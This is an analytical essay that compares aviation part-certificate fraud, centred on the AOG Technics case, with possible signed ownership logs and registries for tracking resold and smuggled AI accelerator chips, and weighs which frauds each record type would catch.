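| 3 | Destroyed | Maker | None (0) | 2029 | 24 | 34 |
| 9 | Replacement for GPU 3 | Maker | Large cloud company (2) | 2029 | 00 | 35 |
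| 9 | Sold in server | Large cloud company | Broker (3) | 2030 | 35 | 03 |
| 9 | Sold separately | Broker | University (5) | 2030 | 03 | 25 |
| 9 | Sent for scrap | University | Recycler (6) | 2034 | 25 | 86 |
| 9 | Destroyed | Recycler | None (0) | 2034 | 86 | 82 |

GPUs 7 and 8 have the same six events as GPU 6. So do GPUs 1, 2, 4 and 5, except that the broker sells them to the small cloud company (4), which later sends them for scrap. The nine chips produce 51 entries. A real log would name each GPU by its public key instead of a single digit, include the exact date and the event in the digest, and use a digest function that nobody can break by trial and error.

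Suppose the server builder later wants GPU 6 to look newer and changes the year of its sale from 2027 to 2029. The builder can sign the false version with its own private key, and the signature will pass. But the entry's digest is now 66, while the entry that the cloud company signed in 2030 contains the old digest, 60. The builder would need the cloud company to sign again, then the broker, and so on down the chain. A broker who wanted to change the same year couldn't even sign the false version, because it doesn't have the builder's key.

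Before paying for GPU 9, the university sends it a challenge, gets its public key and looks the key up in the log. The latest entry lists the broker as owner, so the broker may sell it. The log also shows that GPU 9 is two years younger than the other chips on the same server, which should raise its price. If the broker then tried to sell GPU 6 to a second customer, the log would reject the entry because it would already list the university as the owner.

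The log could also require the chip to sign each transfer, which would show that the seller had it running that day. This can't be an absolute rule, because a failed chip such as GPU 3 may be unable to sign, and new chips in sealed boxes can't sign either. The log would have to accept some transfers on the owner's signature alone and mark them so that later buyers could ask why.

Destruction is the hardest entry to confirm. The recycler's signature shows only that the recycler claims to have destroyed GPU 6, and neither a crushed chip nor an unpowered one on a shelf will answer a challenge. If GPU 6 ever answered one again, the log would show who had signed for its destruction. A false destruction record for an aircraft part can't be caught this way, though an inspector can at least see whether the part has been mutilated.

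Some owners will be unable to sign because they have lost their keys or gone out of business. If the large cloud company had gone bankrupt in 2029, its liquidator would have had to sell the server, and the log would have needed a way to recognize the liquidator's authority. The turbine disk lost its history when airline B closed, and the log would prevent a similar loss only if somebody could make exceptions. But a thief could exploit any exception by claiming to have bought the chips from a company that no longer exists.

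Brokers would object to a public list of their suppliers. The log could show a key for each owner and leave the names with the registry, so the university could verify an unbroken chain of signatures without learning where the broker bought the server. But then the university would not know whom to ask about the three years GPU 6 spent in somebody else's data center. The log could include a signed total of operating hours with each sale, but if only the seller signed it, the buyer would still have to trust the seller.

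Chips already in use would join the log partway through their lives, with a first entry based on whatever invoices the current owner could produce. A buyer could verify a chip's history from that date on, but would have only those invoices for the years before.

### Which parts exist

The device keys, their certificates and the revocation service already exist, though the check is awkward or unavailable for older chips. Most of the rest has only been proposed or applies to other kinds of hardware.

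Nvidia's BlueField-3, a processor that handles network traffic, can hold certificates from both Nvidia and the device's owner. According to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company writes the device's own certificate into write-protected memory during production and leaves additional slots for customers. An owner could use a slot to certify its ownership of the device. But for the separate security chips that guard other components in its systems, Nvidia supports only certificates that lead back to its own root, so owners can't add their own.

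The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, has an unfinished draft on how to issue an identity certificate to a device. It has "TODO: fill in" where it should explain how to discover a device's keys, and it puts revocation out of scope. Revocation is important for resale because a previous owner's certificate must stop being valid on the day of the sale.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a registry that would come closer to an ownership record. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, would list the serial number and owner of every controlled chip. It could then pick chips at random and tell their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The request would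 also work on chips in a warehouse, which can't answer a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald note that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with the right serial number. Staff could catch this by switching the chip on and challenging its device key.

The registry would ideally include resales abroad, but that needs cooperation from foreign sellers and governments, who may refuse. Some of the reporting it would need already exists on a small scale. One US export program lets approved data center operators receive controlled chips and requires their data centers to keep inventory logs and report to the bureau twice a year.

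None of these includes the step at the center of the example, a transfer that the seller signs and the next buyer can look up. The government's registry would hold owners' names for investigators, and Fleet Intelligence gives each owner a list of its own chips, so neither would help the university find out whether the broker owns GPU 9. Nvidia is in the best position to write the first entry for each chip because it issues the certificates. But it also sells new chips, so it may not want to make used ones easier to trust.

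## The same frauds tried against four kinds of record

Jose Zamora used five methods at AOG Technics. He altered genuine certificates, invented people to sign them, apparently sold worn parts as new, forged memos showing purchases from Safran, and made a tiny firm look like a large one. These methods were enough because his customers mostly compared his papers with one another.

A dealer facing better records would have to find other methods. An authorized person can sign a false statement. A thief can steal a signing key. A seller can send copies of one genuine certificate with several shipments, or agree with the buyer to deceive everyone else. The holder of an accelerator can leave it switched off so it can't answer a challenge.

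The table shows whether a careful buyer would discover each fraud before paying, though real buyers would often check less. With paper, the buyer compares the documents with each other and with the part. With signed certificates, the buyer rejects any that are unsigned and checks that the rest haven't been revoked. With an issuer registry, the buyer looks up the certificate in the issuer's own files. With a device key, the buyer has the accelerator prove that it holds its key, then finds that key in an ownership log where the seller in each transfer has signed it.

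| Fraud | Paper | Signed certificate | Issuer registry | Device key and ownership log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered certificate | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented signatory | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Used part sold as new | Only if wear shows | Not if the seller has the part's original certificate | Only if the registry records use | Earlier owners, yes; hours of use, no |
| False purchase memo | Rarely | Only if the maker signs memos too | Only if it lists the maker's customers | Yes |
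| Respectable-looking firm | No | No | No | No, but the firm must own the chip |
| True signer who lies | No | No | No | Only if another entry contradicts the lie |
| Stolen signing key | No key to steal; forgers copy signatures | Not until revocation | Yes, unless the thief can also write to the registry | Yes, unless the thief also has the chip |
| Genuine certificate reused | No | No | Only if it deducts quantities | Yes |
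| Seller and buyer collude | No | No | No | No |
| Item kept offline | No check of the item | No check of the item | No check of the item | The buyer gets no answer, which may be innocent |

Only accelerators can use the last column. A seal can't hold a device key, so AOG's customers could have had a registry at best.

### What gets past a digital signature

Digital signatures would have stopped Zamora from editing certificates or inventing inspectors, but they would have been less effective against selling worn dampers as new. A new part usually leaves the factory with a genuine certificate, and the signature on it still verifies after the part has flown for years. If the certificates that TAP's technician emailed him had been signed, Zamora could still have sent them out unchanged with any worn part whose part number matched. He would have had to find parts to match the certificates, which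 is slower than editing the certificates.

Signatures work better against false repair claims. Aviation Week's *Unapproved Aircraft Parts May Be More Of A Problem Than You Realize* describes two Florida residents who pleaded guilty in 2023 to conspiring to sell parts with counterfeit tags. They had obtained parts "as removed" (straight off an aircraft) and falsified papers to show that a shop had overhauled or inspected them. If buyers had insisted on signed certificates, the sellers would have needed a repair shop willing to lie, because those parts had no genuine overhaul certificate to copy.

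A lying signer is hard to catch because the signature is real. In Texas, a seller named Hsu acknowledged in writing that certain chips had to stay in the United States unless he had a license to export them. In November 2024 he traveled to North Carolina to inspect a shipment, then sent shipping papers that described it as "Computer Servers". According to Covering Katy, a local news site, the chips went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without the required license. If Hsu had digitally signed both the acknowledgment and the shipping papers, the signatures would have verified.

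The maker's own employees may also commit the fraud, and one with signing authority wouldn't need to forge anything. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over alleged forgeries that covered up exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says the nine reportedly included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees.

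The best protection against a signer who lies is a second signer whom the lie would hurt. The next airline's log can expose a false cycle count on a turbine disk, and a buyer who has to countersign a chip's condition on delivery has a reason to test it first. Signatures also make the liar easier to prosecute. Zamora could apologize for "confusion" over his papers, but someone who denied a digital signature would have to explain how somebody else used the key.

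Suppose a repair shop signs 40 certificates a week and discovers that somebody copied its signing key ten weeks ago. Revoking the key puts about 400 genuine certificates in doubt, because the thief's signatures look the same as the shop's. A registry can quickly separate the genuine certificates from the forgeries, which match no work order in the shop's files. But if the registry accepts any entry with a valid signature, the thief can register the forgeries too.

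With an ownership log, a buyer can check the chip as well as its record. A thief with a cloud company's key could sign GPU 6 over to himself, but a buyer who sent the GPU a challenge would find that the thief didn't have it. If he had stolen the GPU too, he could sell it until the company reported the theft.

A buyer can't tell from any of these records whether a firm is honest. The companies in five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment appeared legitimate, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), and a shell company can get a key for the log as easily as a university can. Checking the firm's age wouldn't have exposed AOG, which was eight years old when TAP became suspicious. But a good signature makes the seller's reputation less important. If the engine maker has signed the certificate and its registry shows the seals still unsold,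 a buyer can risk buying from an unknown broker, though somebody still has to look at the seals.

### One certificate, three shipments

Signatures would have stopped AOG from reusing its forged certificates, but a dealer could reuse a genuine one and pass every signature check.

Suppose a broker buys 500 new seals with certificate 70311, which the engine maker has digitally signed. The broker also buys 1,000 seals without papers and ships 500 seals to each of three customers, with a copy of the certificate in each shipment.

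In the toy arithmetic used earlier for the turbine disk's record, the digits of "70311, 500" add up to 17, and the maker's signature is 8. Each customer calculates 8³ = 512, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 17, which matches the digit sum. The check passes for all three customers because their files are identical.

| Shipment | Buyer | Signature | Registry that lists certificates | Registry that deducts quantities |
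|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spanish airline | Valid | Certificate exists, for 500 seals | 500 available; accepts 500, leaving 0 |
| 2 | Kenyan repair shop | Valid | Certificate exists, for 500 seals | 0 available; refuses |
| 3 | Canadian airline | Valid | Certificate exists, for 500 seals | 0 available; refuses |

The registry that deducts quantities refuses 1,000 seals, which matches the surplus, but it only counts claims and can't check which seals are genuine. If the broker sends a box of unpapered seals to Spain first, the registry accepts that shipment and refuses the genuine seals when they reach Kenya. The refusals are still useful because they give the maker a certificate number and the broker's name within days, and somebody can then open all three boxes.

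The registry also works only if customers use it. If the Spanish airline never reports its purchase, the registry still shows 500 seals available and accepts the Kenyan shipment, so 1,000 seals get through on a certificate for 500. If each customer independently has a 50% chance of using the registry, about 1,190 of the 1,500 seals get through on average. At 90%, the average falls to about 650.

If the registry only deducted each sale, it would block honest resales. Suppose the Spanish airline fits 100 of its seals and wants to sell the other 400. The balance is already zero, so the registry would reject the sale. The registry would need an account for each holder and transfers between them, like a bank. The airline's account would receive 500 seals, the airline would write off the 100 it fitted, and it could then sell up to 400.

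The write-off would also make it harder to sell worn seals as new, because nobody could reuse a written-off seal's share of the certificate. This works only if storeroom staff record every box of cheap parts that leaves the shelf. If they fall behind, the account shows more unused seals than the airline has, and a dishonest employee could use the surplus to sell worn seals as new.

### When seller and buyer agree

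The registry exposed the broker because the Kenyan shop wanted to know whether its seals were genuine. A buyer who colludes with the seller has no such interest. The US Department of Justice alleges that people at a server manufacturer worked with their supposed customer, Company-1, and the alleged scheme would have passed every test in the ownership log.

The manufacturer would have signed an entry naming Company-1 as the owner, which was true at the time. Company-1 would then have shipped the servers to China without signing anything. The log would still list Company-1 as the owner, with genuine signatures all the way back to Nvidia. End-user statements would have failed in the same way, because Company-1 would have signed them itself.

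The device key helps only if someone uses it to test the actual machines. If inspectors sent their challenges over the internet, Company-1 could forward each one to the server in China and return a genuine reply. The inspectors could tell that the server was in the wrong place only by measuring the delay.

Inspectors don't need to test every server. Records in the five prosecutions mention an inspection involving 2,107 servers, too many to start and challenge in a day. If a tenth of them were fake, a random sample of 22 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one fake. If only 1% were fake, the inspectors would need to test about 220 for the same chance. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves and not tell the customer which servers are in it until they arrive to do the inspection.

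Outside information can also expose a colluding buyer. In November 2026 Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. TechSpot reports that Gigabyte, which built the system, matched the numbers to a sale to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and it told reporters that it would stop shipments if this customer had broken its agreement. But it believed it had already sent the customer smaller shipments after that sale. Gigabyte could identify the buyer from its sales records once somebody had found the machine, but it couldn't learn from them that the machine had moved.

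In aviation, collusion usually has to involve an employee, because the airline has to fly the part. AOG's contact inside TAP was a technician, but he sent his last batch of certificates two years before TAP first bought from AOG, and Picken doesn't suggest that he helped the parts pass inspection. An airline can guard against a dishonest buyer or inspector by having someone in another department check the registry. A regulator has no such control over a customer like Company-1.

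Keeping a chip offline is the simplest way to evade tracking. The American Bazaar described Nvidia's tracking software, then still in development, as an update customers could choose to install, so a smuggler could decline it. If a rule required chips to report regularly, regulators would have to decide how many could stop reporting before they investigated. A cloud company with 10,000 accelerators might lose 45 a year at the replacement rate measured at an American supercomputing center, or 600 at the failure rate Meta had while training Llama 3. A smuggler could therefore pass off a few hundred missing chips as failures. Regulators could make this harder by asking the owner to produce the failed chips, or the maker to confirm that it received them under warranty.

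### Where the aviation comparison holds

The comparison fits the honest second-hand market best. The small cloud company and TAP's engine shop both bought from a broker they had little means of judging, and both could have learned a lot by asking the maker. In some ways the cloud company is better placed, because its eight H100s have individual serial numbers and device keys. If someone sent copies of one certificate with three shipments of eight, the serial numbers would show it.

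An airline wants accurate records because it depends on the parts and has to answer to the regulator. But a chip smuggler's customer in Shenzhen already knows where the chip is and wants a record showing that it is still in Malaysia, because an accurate record would show the US government its real location.

This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Aviation Week counts about 500 criminal indictments between the 1990s investigations and 2000 for making, distributing or installing unapproved parts, so some of the accused were installers. In China, some owners of restricted equipment needed accurate records. Reuters found that Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to a former controller of Megaspeed had used to secure financing, according to TechSpot. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and the records don't show how every machine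 arrived. But buyers who want to borrow against their chips can't keep false records for everyone, because a lender wants to know exactly which machines it can seize.

The greatest difference is at installation. A mechanic who fits a seal must have evidence that it is airworthy, and can lose a license or face prosecution for ignoring the requirement, while nobody has to approve an AI chip before a technician puts it in a rack. The aviation rule didn't stop AOG's parts, because the mechanics believed the false evidence. But it gives everyone earlier in the supply chain a reason to keep papers, and it allowed regulators to get the parts removed once the papers had proved false.

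US export law does put a check at the sale. Under guidance quoted by the Senate Banking Committee, the government may treat sellers who go ahead with unresolved concerns as having known about a violation, and deliberately ignoring damaging information can increase the penalty. This gives Nvidia and the server makers a reason to question their customers, but it doesn't help with a resale they never hear about. In late November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries. That is better than blacklisting Megaspeed alone, though somebody can always set up another company.

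### Looking for an installation gate

Warranty is the easiest candidate, because Nvidia already refuses service to diverted machines. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* reports that, after the Supermicro arrests, an Nvidia spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" for this reason. But Chinese buyers pay about double the American price of $550,000 for a black-market DGX B300 server without support, which suggests otherwise.

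A rough calculation shows why a buyer might accept losing the warranty. At a failure rate of 6% a year, an eight-GPU server would average about one GPU failure every two years. Even if each failure cost an eighth of the server's full price, or about $69,000, the expected loss would be roughly $33,000 a year, which is 6% of the premium the buyer has already paid. The cost could be much higher if spare parts were unavailable and one failure stopped the whole server, but losing the warranty still looks like a modest deterrent. It may not deter buyers of used H100s at all, because the warranty may have already expired.

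Nvidia similarly argues that diverted servers often don't last long because they receive no official support or updates. Jacobs reports this view in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, but also notes that smuggling has continued. A chip keeps working without updates, and unless Nvidia ties each update to particular device keys, a buyer may be able to get a copy of the update from someone with a lawful server. Updates matter more to buyers who need security fixes or want to run the newest software.

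Nvidia could restrict updates to chips with a valid entry in an ownership log by encrypting the updates for individual device keys. Representative Foster's planned license check would go further and stop an unlicensed chip from connecting at all. That check comes closest to the mechanic's duty because it happens where someone wants to use the chip, however the chip got there.

The same mechanism could shut down honest owners. If the log wrongly listed the small cloud company's GPUs as stolen, the company would lose its computing capacity while it argued with Nvidia. An attacker who controlled the license server could do this to thousands of customers. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia objects to any feature that would let someone disable exported chips remotely without the user's consent. An expiring license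 isn't technically the same as a remote command, but either would leave the customer with chips that don't work.

A milder version would refuse updates to a chip with a disputed record while leaving its current software running, and give the owner 90 days to respond. It would do less to stop smugglers but would avoid the worst mistakes.

Cloud hosting is the third candidate. Many accelerators need a data center's power and cooling, and the operator could ask for a chip's ownership record before connecting it, much as a receiving inspector asks for a release certificate. This could work well against theft, because someone who bought stolen servers in California would have to find a host that doesn't check ownership, and that host would risk trouble with the police.

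It would work poorly against diversion into China, where the buyer or a friendly company may run the data center. Nvidia requires some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, but only those it selects. The Commerce Department said on November 17 that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Those restrictions would apply at the border, before the chips reach a data center.

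Hosts are in a better position to control who uses the chips. Some Chinese firms rent computing power in overseas data centers, which is a separate concern from where the chips are. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, and Gigabyte already tells customers that they can't rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. An ownership log would list the servers' owners but not their current renters, so hosts would need to keep customer records too.

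Of the three, hosting is the most practical checkpoint for honest markets, because it requires no new hardware and data centers already have to inspect what they connect. Only a license check in the chip could work against a buyer who controls the data center, but its risks to honest owners make it a poor first step.

### What a registry costs honest resellers

The strongest argument for a registry is that it would speed up recalls. AOG's court deadline for listing its sales came 105 days after TAP first asked about its damper, and airlines had to search their own files in the meantime. If every holder of seals had had a registry account, the maker could have listed the accounts in an afternoon. It would have known which engines the seals were in only if shops had recorded an engine number with each write-off.

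Paper can speed up a recall too. CFM and Safran told TAP not to use any part with a certificate signed by the person named on the damper's form. A receiving clerk could search for that name, though AOG had used others. For accelerators, a serial number search is much faster. Bloomberg published its story on a Friday and Gigabyte reported its match the following Monday, but the server had left Gigabyte about a year earlier. A registry can make the search faster, but it doesn't help anyone learn sooner that a search is needed.

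Brokers have more reason to guard their trading records when a competitor runs the registry. An engine maker that sells new seals, for example, could use the registry to learn who was buying surplus ones. The registry can show a buyer only whether enough seals are available, and a neutral operator could hold the owners' names and release them only for a recall or under a court order. Large trades might still reveal the owners, since few companies can sell 10,000 seals at once.

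The direct cost matters most for small orders. Switching on a used H100, sending it a challenge and signing the transfer might take half an hour, or $50 of a technician's time, which is about 0.25% of the roughly $20,000 that each GPU in a used eight-GPU server is worth. A £10 lookup fee would be about 0.03% of the value of a typical AOG box, with about 285 parts worth £33,000, but nearly 10% of the price of three washers at £35 each. Registries could charge by value, or waive the fee for the smallest sales and check them afterwards.

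Wrongly refusing a genuine item could cost more. In the example of the three shipments, the Kenyan repair shop may be holding the only 500 genuine seals but be unable to sell them because of their record. A distributor that had bought them in good faith would still have lost its money. A clerk who types 2650 instead of 6250 can cause the same problem. A workable registry therefore needs a quick way to appeal to a person who can correct an entry, and it must keep both versions so that nobody can use a correction to hide a fraud.

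Honest resellers also suffer without a registry. The prosecution in the AOG case told the court that Aero Engine Solutions and Sentinel, two of the smaller victims, had lost established customers. Their measured losses of $280,000 and $75,000 don't include the future business they lost with those customers. With a registry, a distributor could have shown angry customers that its seals were in good standing on the day it bought them.

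Missing records are a harder problem, which aviation has faced many times without solving. The Aviation Suppliers Association points out that when nobody required back-to-birth records for a type of part, the records often don't exist for older stock. Demanding them punishes owners for following the rules of the time. The owner of the turbine disk with the missing log can cautiously estimate how many flights it has made, but no similar calculation can show who owned a GPU in 2024.

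If a log accepted older chips with their earlier history unverified, buyers would want a discount. If they expected one unverified chip in fifty to be stolen, and would lose the whole price if it was, a discount of 2% would cover the risk. But owners who find their invoices will move their chips out of the unverified group, so stolen chips will make up more of that group and the discount will rise. Large cloud companies could slow this by registering their whole fleets from their purchase records before they sell any chips. The problem should also fade as today's accelerators wear out, which aviation can't expect because its parts may stay in service for decades.

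A registry run by Nvidia alone would create a different dependence, because Nvidia would decide which chips it listed. Nvidia could also close the service, charge more for it or make an error that no one else could correct. An insider could add a false entry. Regulation would probably offer limited protection, since aviation's rules let an American repair station discard its copies of records after two years.

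Several organizations could each keep a full copy of the log, so a buyer could check Nvidia's answer against another copy. Each additional copy would be another place where brokers' trading records could leak, so the copies should contain account numbers and digests, and only the neutral operator should hold the names. The operator could also sign and date its reply to every lookup. A buyer who kept that reply could prove what the registry had shown on the day of the sale, even if Nvidia later changed the entry or shut the service down.
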